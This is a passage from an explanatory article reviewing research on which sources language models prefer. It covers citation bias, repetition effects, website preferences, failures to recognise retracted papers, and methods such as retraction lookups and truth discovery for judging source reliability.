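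This figure isn't an error rate, because AI-generated pages can be accurate and people also publish errors. It does point to a risk among rarely cited domains, because AI makes it cheap to fill many small sites with text, including pages planted to influence AI answers. Restricting a search engine to the most visited domains would remove many of these pages, but it would also remove specialist sources and would still allow the satirical Facebook post.

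## Which sources language models prefer

A language model with a search tool has to choose which of the returned results to use, and a model without one has to name sources from memory. In both situations models prefer some sources, meaning they pick them more often than equally suitable ones.

### References from memory

When models write references from memory, they favour papers that already have many citations, even more than human authors do. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) removed the references cited in the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to supply the missing references. About 64% of its suggestions were real papers. The median citation count of these real papers was 1,326 higher than that of the references the human authors had chosen. The preference persisted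 after controls for year, venue, title length and number of authors.

Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, gave GPT-4o the titles and abstracts of 10,000 papers from all fields of research and asked for a reference list for each. Of about 275,000 suggestions, 43% matched a real publication. Around 90% of the matches were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' own references.

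Leaving out suggestions that match no real paper could produce some of this gap, because if a model garbles obscure titles, the remaining suggestions will be mostly famous papers. Algaba and colleagues therefore compared the real suggestions for each paper with an equal number of the most-cited works in its reference list. The suggestions still had more citations. They were also about as close to the paper's subject as the human references, so the model wasn't just listing famous papers regardless of topic.

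*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, March 2026), an audit of ten models, found the same preference for highly cited work. Naser asked the models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The median citation count of the real references ranged from 359 to 1,132 across models, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields. Naser doesn't give a source for the 50 to 100 range, and the prompts asked for "influential" or "foundational" work, which should have many citations.

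The typical paper is also the wrong standard for judging a model's references. Suppose a topic has one paper with 500 citations and 50 papers with ten each. The median paper has ten citations, but half of all references go to the paper with 500. A model that copied human habits exactly would cite that paper half the time, and its references would look heavily biased if compared with the median paper. The two earlier studies avoided this problem by comparing models with human authors.

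The same example suggests why models favor well-known papers more than people do. A well-known title appears often in the training text, so it becomes the most probable reference on its topic. If the model always cites that title, the paper receives all of the model's citations even if it receives only half of the human ones. The model must also reproduce a title word for word, which is harder if the title was rare in its training text.

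Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this second step by checking 100 references that GPT-4.1 wrote on 20 computer science topics. Only 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper. Among the real papers, a tenfold increase in citations was associated with a rise of about 0.2 in the similarity between the model's version and the correct record, where 1 means identical. Niimi found a turning point at around 90 citations, and above about 1,200 the model reproduced most records almost word for word. The model got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than journal names and page numbers. These thresholds come from a small sample and one model, and Niimi used citations as a stand-in for appearances in the training text, which outsiders can't count.

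Agreement between models can help identify invented references. Of the titles that only one of Naser's ten models named, 16.5% matched a real publication, compared with 95.6% of those named by three or more, since different models rarely invent the same title. Agreement is good evidence that a paper exists, but not that its findings are correct. Keeping only the references that several models agree on would probably also discard many real but obscure papers.

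### Choosing from the same thirty papers

If models favour famous papers only because they remember them better, the preference should disappear when they can read all the candidates. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tested models under these conditions, using 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training one model to imitate another. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded both obscure papers and classics.

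For each of 120 prompts, a model received 30 of these papers at random and wrote a short review or position piece citing at most ten. It saw the real titles and abstracts, but the researchers invented author names, shuffled the years and left out journals and citation counts. Without the limit of ten, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable preference.

The null model, which represents a writer with no preferences, picks at random from the same 30 papers and cites as many as the language model did. A given paper appears in a quarter of the prompts, and a writer who uses all ten citations picks a third of the papers shown. The paper's chance of a citation in any one prompt is therefore 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. Over 120 prompts it should collect about ten citations, and its chance of collecting none is:

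(1 − 1/12)^120 ≈ 0.00003

Under the null model, some papers still get more citations than others by chance, so the 12 most-cited papers get 15.6% of the citations instead of exactly 10%.

All 11 language models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, concentrated their citations more than this. Their 12 most-cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, and each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper appeared about 30 times. The models' preferences were also similar, with an average correlation of 0.65, so using all 11 in equal shares would remove only 28% of the excess overlap between reference lists.

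Eight experts in the field completed 53 of the same prompts. The 12 papers they cited most received 18.9% of their citations, compared with 18.7% under the null model for those prompts and 24.5% to 31.9% for the language models. The experts only selected papers, while the models also wrote a text, but the models' choices were still concentrated when they only listed papers.

This suggests that relevance doesn't explain which papers the models preferred, since experts should recognize relevant papers too. However, one person completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so the comparison is largely between 11 models and one reader. The experts' choices in one half of the prompts also didn't predict their choices in the other half. That could mean they judged each set of papers individually, but hurried or careless choices would produce the same result. Nobody assessed whether the experts' selections were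 better than the models'.

The experiment rules out several other explanations. Every paper had the same chance of appearing and carried no real sign of status, so search rankings, visible citation counts and famous names can't have caused the concentration. Alemohammad and colleagues also removed the few invented references before counting. When GPT-5 mini repeated the task with paraphrased titles and abstracts, its preferences barely changed. The models tended to favour papers on core methods over those on applications.

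The experiment can't rule out that the models had learned from their training text which ideas attract citations. In later rounds, the pool also included papers written by the models, and the models agreed much less about these than about the real papers (a correlation of 0.20 compared with 0.68). Agreement would drop in this way if it came partly from what the models had learned about the real literature. But each model still had stable favourites among the generated papers, so memories of particular papers can't be the whole explanation.

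### Fewer critical citations

Models also change how a text describes the work it cites. In *Citing Less Critically* (September 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues removed 63,944 sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language processing. They gave six models the sentences before and after each gap, the paper's title and the section heading, and had them write a replacement with the same number of references. Another model then classified each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or only mentioning it.

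People wrote contrasting sentences in 19% of cases, compared with 11% to 17% for the models. Five of the six models also wrote more supporting sentences than people did, up to 41% compared with 21%. When the models replaced a contrasting sentence, their version was contrasting only 35% to 51% of the time and supporting 13% to 31% of the time.

Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a model can't reproduce an author's objection if the only sentence stating it is missing. But that doesn't explain why the models wrote more supporting sentences. Giving GPT-5.1 a web search tool left its softer tone essentially unchanged.

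In supporting sentences, the models cited more popular papers than the human authors had, with up to about 4.5 times as many citations. The gap was much smaller in contrasting sentences, where two models chose less-cited papers than people did. The models also chose older papers, especially in contrasting sentences, where human authors tend to discuss recent competitors. Human authors cited themselves or a direct co-author in 7% to 10% of cases, while no model cited those same people in more than 1.6%.

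Fewer critical sentences would make a literature harder to judge. In the muscle-disease papers that Greenberg traced, a doubtful claim gained authority partly because authors left out contrary data. If authors accept a model's softer wording, readers who check the text as well as the citation count will find fewer warnings. Liu and colleagues studied one field, and the sentences they examined were written without an author's guidance, so the effect on published papers may be smaller.

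### When sources in the prompt disagree

A model that searches the web often receives pages that contradict one another. In 2024, Alexander Wan and colleagues found that models relied mainly on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features such as scientific references. The researchers examined what the evidence looked like, but not who had provided it.

In a January 2026 study, Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting facts about invented people and places. They recorded the probability a model gave each answer, then added the names of invented sources and measured how much the probability changed. Because the facts and sources were fictional, the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge of them.

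All 13 models gave more weight to a fact with a named source than to one without. They usually ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also preferred more popular outlets and accounts.

Because repetition reversed the preference for the government source, Schuster and colleagues tested whether the models were responding to extra sources or to extra text:

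| How the social media version appeared | Sources behind it | Average change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Once, naming two users | 2 | 6 percentage points |
| Twice, each time from a different user | 2 | 34 percentage points |
| Twice, both times from the same user | 1 | 30 percentage points |

The models changed their preferences a great deal when one user's text appeared twice but little when a second user endorsed a single copy, even though only the second user could add evidence. Telling them to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order.

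Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, to ignore repetition. They kept an unchanged copy of it as a teacher. The student learned to give the same answers when one version appeared twice as the teacher gave when each appeared once. Its loss was:

loss = 0.2 × (difference from the teacher without repetition) + 0.8 × (difference from the teacher with repetition)

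In both terms, the teacher saw the text without repetition. In conflicts between a government source and an unnamed one, this training, combined with an instruction to consider the sources, reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to about 9.6 percentage points. The model's preference for the government source fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, 72.5% of its original size. The correction also worked on types of source not in the training examples. Schuster and colleagues don't know whether it would work on ordinary web pages, where copies differ in wording and a source's identity is often unclear.

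### Credentials and familiar names

A model may also respond to a source's credentials. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (February 2026), Khan, Amani and colleagues tested 12 models in two ways. They asked the models directly which of two sources was better. They also showed them two texts with the same meaning but different source labels and asked which text was better. Since the content was equivalent, a consistent choice in the second test revealed a preference for the source.

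The models' stated preferences often differed from their choices, so asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to predict what it will choose. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour news accounts with fewer followers, but it tended to choose texts from accounts with more. Models also treated sources described as "established in" a given year differently from sources described by the equivalent age in years. They were most consistent about a journal's h5-index, which is the h-index of its articles from the past five years. All of them favoured a higher index, both when asked and when choosing.

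Some models in Khan and colleagues' study preferred accounts with fewer followers, whereas all 13 in Schuster and colleagues' *Whose Facts Win?* preferred those with more. The tasks differed: Khan and colleagues asked models to choose the article with higher journalistic standards, while Schuster and colleagues asked which of two facts was right. A claim that models trust popular accounts should therefore specify the task.

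Frequent mention doesn't fully explain why models prefer some real news outlets to others. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets' names appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text. Fox News appeared with it often, but the models ranked it low. CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often, and the models ranked them high. Models presumably learn from what people say about an outlet as well as from how often they mention it.

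These studies gave models a few matched texts, whereas search agents choose among real pages that differ in many ways. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (October 2026), Song, Park and colleagues tested 12 such agents, including several 2026 models, on 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and scholarly papers. They compared items from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated the search results so that position couldn't explain the choice. Every agent preferred some websites and avoided others in all three areas.

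The agents' preference for certain websites could outweigh the user's request. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of items in which one met one requirement fewer than the other and the agent selected exactly one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred website and the better one from an avoided website, the agents typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. That figure was 19% when both websites were neutral and 2% when the preferred and avoided websites were swapped.

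Other differences between the items could have contributed to this, so Song and colleagues also swapped the website labels and left the text unchanged. In scholarly search, agents were 9 to 21 percentage points more likely to choose the same paper when it had a preferred label than when it had an avoided one. These choices measure how well an item appears to satisfy a request, not whether a paper's findings are true. Still, an agent that chooses this way can pass over a better source because of where it is hosted.

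Training can create such a preference even if nobody rewards it. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products from invented shops. In one version, the same shop supplied the better product in 80% of the training pairs, and the models learned to treat its name as a sign of quality. They chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good, compared with about 50% when the training pairs were balanced.

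### When to defer to a source's standing

A shortcut like this is reasonable if the source's record provides information that the text in front of the model doesn't. A civil registry has access to birth records that a random social media user lacks, so a model should usually prefer the registry's version of a birth date. A source's standing also has to fit the subject. Khan and colleagues found that models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* label 96% of the time for health papers but only 19% for computer vision papers, which is sensible when the texts are otherwise equivalent.

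Deference is harder to justify when the model can check the point directly. Some of Song and colleagues' agents assumed that a preferred shop had low prices when the search result gave no price. Adding the same suitable price to both products reduced the preference in all five models, by 3 to 28 percentage points. A follower count is a weak reason to defer because it mainly measures attention. Institutions can have a stake in the answer, and an individual may be the real expert. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

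Repeated reports call for a similar judgement about where the information came from. Suppose a registry is right 95% of the time and a social media user 70% of the time, they disagree on a question with two possible answers, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of the registry are:

(0.95 × 0.30) ÷ (0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 8.1

This gives the registry's answer a probability of about 89%. Ten more copies of the user's post should not change that. A second user who independently reached the first user's answer would lower it to 78%, and it would take four independent users in total to make their answer more likely than the registry's. If the second user copies the first 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, and otherwise judges independently, the registry's probability falls only to 88%.

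A truthful model should try to trace reports to their origins and give little weight to copies. Forty news sites that reprint one agency's story amount to roughly one report, plus whatever checking their editors did. Deleting similar passages before the model processes them would be too crude, because two independent witnesses may describe an event in almost the same words. If the model can't determine whether reports are independent, it should disclose this and not present their number as confirmation.

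Schuster and colleagues also gave their 13 models two contradictory facts with no sources, so the evidence didn't settle the question. The models could answer that the question was unanswerable, but eight of them gave that option a probability of less than 10%.

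## Retracted papers in the literature and in AI answers

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice that anyone can look up. This makes retraction a clearer test of citation counts than a failed replication, which leaves room for argument about what went wrong. A retracted paper keeps its old citations and usually gains new ones, so a tool that relies on citation counts will treat a highly cited retracted paper as a strong source.

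The blog Retraction Watch maintains the most comprehensive public database of retractions. The copy dated 30 October 2026 covers 62,735 retracted papers (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026, *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*). Journals issued 13,210 of these retractions in 2023, about half of them for papers from paper mills, businesses that produce and sell fake research.

A retracted paper isn't necessarily wrong. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) points out that journals also retract papers for plagiarism, duplicate publication and ethical violations, which may leave the findings intact. Journals had retracted and then replaced or republished 26 of the 219 well-known retracted or questionable papers in the study.

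The best-known example of republication is PREDIMED, a Spanish trial that found that a Mediterranean diet reduced heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by about 30%. In 2018 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the 2013 paper because the researchers had not assigned all participants to diets at random. The journal published a corrected analysis with similar results at the same time. An AI system that cites the 2013 paper without noting the retraction therefore misrepresents the paper's status, although the finding it reports is still roughly correct.

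### Citations before and after retraction

Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with other papers from the same journals and years. In each of the five years before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. High citation counts were therefore, if anything, a slight warning sign. But people examine well-known papers more closely, so journals may discover more of the problems in them.

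Citations then fell to 0.66 times those of the comparison papers in the year after retraction and 0.47 times in the following year. Scientists respond to retractions, but many continue to cite the papers. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, studied 7,813 retracted papers in the medical database PubMed. On average, these papers had received 15.6 citations by the end of the year they were retracted and another 6.2 afterwards, an increase of about 40%.

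Hsiao and Schneider found 13,252 passages that cited a retracted paper after the year of its retraction, and only 722 of them (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. They searched the surrounding sentences for words such as "retracted" and "withdrawn", so they may have missed a few acknowledgments that were worded differently. Some citing authors may also have submitted their papers before the retraction, although leaving out citations from the year of retraction should exclude most of these cases.

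Authors who cite a retracted paper are more likely to mention the retraction if it is notorious. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier study of citations to Wakefield's paper on vaccines and autism, which found that the share acknowledging the retraction rose from 38% in 2005–2010 to 72% in 2011–2018. *A qualitative and quantitative analysis of open citations to retracted articles* (Heibi, 2020) found that the number of citations to Wakefield's paper also kept rising. A system that reads the citing sentences could learn that this paper is discredited, but it would find almost no warnings about a typical retracted paper.

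Some comparisons of citation counts before and after retraction understate the effect of retraction. Journals often retract papers soon after publishing them, which leaves little time for citations before the retraction and many years for citations after it. In Hsiao and Schneider's data, 55% of retractions came within two years of publication. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* makes such a comparison and reports that 238 of 792 cited papers (30%) had more citations after retraction than before.

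Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, avoided this problem by matching 5,256 retracted papers with papers that had the same number of citations up to the year of retraction. Over the next five years, the retracted papers with the most earlier citations lost the most citations compared with their matches. They also tended to lose a larger share of their expected citations, although some of the differences between groups were not significant. Memon and colleagues propose that this happens because people mostly pass on news of a retraction to others who know the finding, so the news spreads better when more people know it.

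Scientists may therefore be more likely to learn of a retraction when the paper is famous, but this does little to improve a tool that ranks papers by total citations, because those totals never fall.

### Online attention and Wikipedia

Retracted papers also attract more attention online. *Online Engagement with Retracted Articles* (2022) reports an average of 7.09 original tweets for retracted papers and 5.64 for comparable ones. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern across social media, news and other sites in 2022. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) summarize that work in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* and note that the attention has often run out before the retraction. Many people who heard about the finding may therefore never hear that the journal withdrew it.

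Wikipedia editors often take years to deal with a retracted source. Shi and colleagues identified 845 citations on English Wikipedia that needed correction because editors had added them either before the retraction or afterward without a warning. The median time to correction was 3.68 years, and 278 of the citations (33%) were still uncorrected in October 2024.

Wikipedia editors were slower to correct citations to retracted papers that had more academic citations. The correction rate was 15% lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the citation count. Shi and colleagues suggest that editors may hesitate to challenge a source that seems authoritative. This is consistent with Memon and colleagues' result, because scientists can stop citing a famous paper in new work while old Wikipedia articles still cite it.

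Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only if editors removed it or added a warning to the main text. A program called RetractionBot adds warnings to the reference list, which many readers never look at. Editors corrected citations faster after the bot flagged them, so even an automatic warning that is easy to miss may help.

### Asking models about retracted papers

In September 2024, Thelwall and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of 217 papers from their collection and asked it to assess each paper's quality 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error. The model gave 73% of the papers an average grade between 3 and 4, on a scale where 4 means "world leading". For nearly all of the papers, journals had acted or critics had publicly questioned the work before the model's training data ended in October 2023.

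The prompts included no question about retractions, so the model may have known about them without mentioning them. But an expert reviewer who knew of a retraction would surely have mentioned it. The model also did not give noticeably lower grades to the most widely discussed papers, although it had probably seen more text about their problems.

Thelwall and colleagues then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About 66% of the answers were at least partly positive, and 1% stated that the claim was false. Some of the claims may be true, so 66% isn't an error rate. One claim, that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, is certainly false because the only fossil of this supposed species was a forgery. The journal retracted the cheetah paper in 2012, yet all ten answers accepted its claim. The answers were more cautious about some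 health claims and consistently expressed doubt about three claims on COVID-19.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, and asked whether each had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B classified 82% of them as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84%, and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%. The models' answers often pointed out that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that the models were searching the supplied text rather than drawing on their training.

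However, all three models correctly identified the same 14 retracted papers, when fewer than one would be expected by chance, so they had learned something about retractions. They also rarely called an ordinary paper retracted, making this mistake only 28 times in nearly 49,000 usable answers when Thelwall asked about 34,070 ordinary papers by title and abstract.

In this test, the models answered "no" for about 85% of the retracted papers and almost 100% of the others. A "yes" was therefore strong evidence of retraction, but a "no" lowered the odds that a paper was retracted by only about 15%. Even the correct "yes" answers often came with a wrong explanation or an invented retraction notice.

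A "yes" can also be weak evidence if a model reacts to the author's reputation. Konradin Metze and colleagues tested this with the work of Joachim Boldt, a German researcher who has the most retractions on Retraction Watch's list. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, they gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers: 50 of Boldt's retracted papers, 50 of his valid ones, and 32 by other people named J. Boldt.

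On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes. They were therefore less than three times as likely to flag a retracted Boldt paper as a valid one. The chatbots seem to have learned that many of his papers were retracted without learning which ones. When the researchers asked seven of the chatbots again three months later, some answers changed to vague warnings that a paper was "worth double-checking".

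### Retracted papers in AI answers

People ask about topics more often than about a particular paper's status, so it matters whether a system uses retracted work when no one has asked about it. Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025). According to another account of the study, ChatGPT used retracted papers without a warning in more than 70% of the prompts, which is inconsistent with five cases out of 21. The lower figure is probably safer because MIT Technology Review interviewed Gu.

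Several of the same researchers ran a larger test in early 2025, reported in *AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025). They took the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked three chatbots which study had reached each one. ChatGPT, again with GPT-4o, based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 46 or 47 of them (the article gives both numbers). Grok 3 did so in 32 answers.

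DeepSeek-V3 used only one retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers, so the low count wasn't due to caution. The questions were so specific that naming the retracted paper was the right response if the answer included a warning. By that standard, ChatGPT did much better than GPT-4o mini did in the quality reports. None of the three chatbots described any of 20 valid papers as retracted.

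In June 2025, MIT Technology Review put questions based on Gu's 21 papers to four tools that people use for research. Elicit referred to 5 of the retracted papers, Perplexity to 11, the Allen Institute's ScholarQA to 17 and Consensus to 18. None of the tools mentioned a retraction.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. They chose the ten most-cited retracted papers, including PREDIMED, and five that journals had retracted shortly before the study. For each paper, they asked each tool to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarize the paper, say whether it had been retracted, and explain why. The table shows how many of the 15 papers each tool handled correctly on all five questions, and how many it included in an overview or list without a warning.

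| Tool | All five answers correct | Included without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

Getting all five answers right is a demanding standard. A tool that answered each question correctly 88% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right for only 53% of papers, the same share as ChatGPT 5. Labenbacher and colleagues also marked an answer wrong if it called a paper "heavily criticized" without saying it was retracted.

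The last three tools in the table were built for research, and none of them got a complete set of answers right. They may be at a disadvantage on direct questions about one paper's status, but they also included retracted papers without a warning at least as often as any of the general chatbots. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools search fixed databases that their developers don't update often enough. If so, specializing in academic papers doesn't make a tool less likely to include retracted ones.

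These tests have narrow samples, and most used free or small models. The newest chatbot tested was the free version of ChatGPT 5 from summer 2025, which far more capable models have since replaced. A current model that opens a paper's web page before citing it could do much better, because publishers usually put the retraction notice there. Results for models without web access should change less, because training data always have a cutoff date and the tested models handled even old retractions poorly.

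### How to look up a retraction

A developer can catch most retracted papers without a better model by having the search tool check each paper it retrieves against the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref distributes. The tool extracts the paper's DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers assign, and converts it to a standard form before looking it up, because the same DOI can appear in capitals or as part of a web address. If the paper has no DOI, the tool can search by its PubMed number or by its title, after removing labels such as "RETRACTED:".

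A paper that matches an entry in the database may not have been retracted, because the database also includes corrections and expressions of concern, which are warnings that a journal issues while it investigates. The tool must check the type of notice and, if possible, the reason. It can then remove the paper, substitute a corrected version if there is one, as there is for PREDIMED, or add the retraction to the model's input so that the answer can mention it. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend that research tools exclude or clearly flag retracted papers by default. They suggest that general chatbots keep these papers with a warning, since people may ask about the history of a discredited claim.

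The tool should do this before the model writes the answer. If it only deletes the reference afterwards, the retracted paper's claim may remain in the text. Models seem to respond to a retraction notice when it is in their input. Thelwall and colleagues accidentally gave GPT-4o mini the retraction notice instead of the abstract for two papers, and it gave those papers average grades of 1.01 and 1.13 out of 4.

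The database also has to be current. At the 2023 rate of about 36 retractions a day, a month-old copy would lack about 1,100 retracted papers. Using more than one source also helps, because PubMed flags only 88.8% of the papers with a PubMed number in the Retraction Watch database as retracted, according to Mohasel Arjomandi.

Some tools had adopted such checks by September 2025. Consensus began combining data from Retraction Watch, publishers and other sources. When MIT Technology Review repeated its test that August, the number of retracted papers in Consensus's answers had fallen from 18 to 5. The company may have changed other things, but a drop of this size suggests the check works, though not perfectly. Elicit said it removed papers that OpenAlex marks as retracted. The Allen Institute said its tool did not yet detect retracted papers automatically.

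### Where lookups fail

Lookups can miss copies of a retracted paper because authors often post it as a preprint or on a personal website, and these versions may have a different DOI or none. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that only 98 of 120 retracted papers had a clear label on any public version. According to Horizons' *AI doesn't recognise when an article has been retracted*, the computer scientist Debora Weber-Wulff blames journals and universities, whose reluctance to mark retractions makes them hard for people to find too. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, doesn't call its database comprehensive, since people have to compile it by hand.

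Checking for a retraction will find nothing until the paper is retracted, even if critics have already published their objections. For the papers in Shi and colleagues' Wikipedia sample, the median time between publication and retraction was 5.3 years.

A retracted result can also remain in unretracted papers, such as a review that includes a retracted trial in its average. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study that followed one retracted paper through two generations of citations. It found 23 papers that relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it directly, so checking their references would not have revealed the problem.

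A tool could flag papers that cite retracted work directly, but this is a weak test. For 10.5 million biomedical papers, Mohasel Arjomandi counted the references that had been retracted by January 2024. Over the next 33 months, papers with at least one such reference were about three times as likely to be retracted as others from the same journal and year. Even so, only about 0.3% of the papers with a retracted reference were themselves retracted, and 84% of all the papers retracted in that period had no such reference. Reviews with many retracted references were almost never retracted, although some of their conclusions may depend on those references.

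Retraction lookups don't help when a model answers from memory without naming a source, because the answer has no DOI to check. For a claim about the earliest cheetah, for example, a system would first have to find the papers behind it and then look up each one.

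## Ways to estimate reliability without counting

Retraction lookups cover only papers that journals have already withdrawn. To judge everything else without relying on popularity, a developer needs evidence such as the accuracy of a source's other statements, the statistics in a paper or the passage behind a citation.

### Scoring a source by its facts

Sources that have usually been right deserve more trust, but identifying them requires knowing which statements are true, and often the only evidence for that is what other sources say. Truth-discovery methods, which computer scientists developed for merging conflicting databases, estimate the accuracy of sources and the truth of statements together. They start by giving every source the same accuracy and use it to calculate the probability that each statement is true. Then they reset each source's accuracy to the average probability of its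 statements, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing significantly.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, score a source with accuracy A, on a question with n possible wrong answers, in a way that amounts to this weight:

weight = n × A/(1 − A)

A source's weight is a likelihood ratio: the probability that it gives the true answer, A, divided by the probability that it gives any particular wrong answer, (1 − A)/n. When independent sources agree, their weights multiply.

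Suppose three websites list the year a bridge opened, and there are ten possible wrong years. Site A, which is 90% accurate, lists 1931. Sites B and C, each 70% accurate, list 1913. A has a weight of 90, and B and C have weights of about 23 each. If B and C are independent, their weights multiply to about 544, which gives 1913 a probability of 85%. If C copied its answer from B, C adds nothing, and 1931 is more likely, at 74%.

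The method detects copying mainly through shared errors. Careful, independent sites will agree on many correct answers but rarely make the same mistake. If a copier takes 80% of its entries from the original, each correct answer that B and C share multiplies the odds of copying by about 1.3, each shared error by about 27, and each disagreement by 0.2. Suppose B and C agree on nine of ten other facts. If all nine shared answers are correct, the odds of copying rise less than threefold. If two of the nine are wrong, the odds rise more than a thousandfold.

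It is harder to tell which site copied the other. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) suggests comparing a site's accuracy on the shared entries with its accuracy on the rest. If a site gets 90% of its own entries right but only 55% of the shared ones, it probably copied the shared ones.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results for 100 books against the covers. A simple majority vote gave the right authors for 71% of these books. Weighting the shops by accuracy raised this to 79%, discounting copies raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. A vote among only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most was right for 58%. Being copied is a kind of popularity, and here the most popular shops were poor sources, although a vote among ten shops also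 has fewer chances to correct an error.

Google researchers applied the same idea to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015). They used 16 programs to extract simple facts from web pages, such as Barack Obama's nationality. The programs made far more errors than the pages contained, so their model estimates separately whether a page states a fact and whether that fact is true. If four programs extract "USA" from a page and a fifth extracts "Kenya", then "Kenya" is probably an extraction error rather than a claim on the page. The researchers used 2.8 billion extracted facts to score the trustworthiness of 5.6 million websites.

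The scores were almost unrelated to PageRank. The researchers manually checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by the new score. The researchers didn't check a sample of low-scoring sites, so the test doesn't show how many reliable sites the method missed.

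The other 15 high-scoring sites failed the check for reasons other than factual errors. Twelve of them mostly stated trivial facts, such as that the films on a Hindi film site are in Hindi. A dishonest site could exploit this by publishing many trivial truths, which would keep its score high despite a few important lies. The method also handles only facts with a single correct value, such as a birthplace, so it couldn't assess the clinic's claim about herbal tea. A site's accuracy on birthplaces is weak evidence about its medical advice.

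The method worked best when the initial accuracy estimates came from Freebase, a large public database of facts. This raised the model's score for ranking true facts above false ones from 0.44 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Freebase also supplied the correct answers for the test, so part of the gain may only reflect agreement with Freebase. Without an outside reference, sites that agree on a falsehood can make one another look accurate.

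Copy detection would reduce that risk, but Dong and colleagues had no way to run it on billions of pages. The 877 bookshops form about 385,000 pairs to compare, while 5.6 million websites form about 16 trillion. Copies can also pass through intermediaries, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out. Without copy detection, each of the 150 or so sites in the Pravda network would count as an independent source.

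### Forecasting whether a finding will replicate

People can forecast whether a finding would replicate, even when the scientific question is too new for the answer to be looked up. The SCORE programme collected such forecasts for 3,000 papers in two ways. In Replication Markets, participants traded assets whose value depended on the outcome of a replication, and the price served as the forecast. In the repliCATS project, groups held a structured discussion of each claim, and the organizers combined the members' estimates mathematically.

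The reported accuracy of 76–78% is the best result for each method. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* gives medians of 73% for the markets and 68% for the groups. These are based on only 37 replications, so the margin of error around 73% is about 14 percentage points either way.

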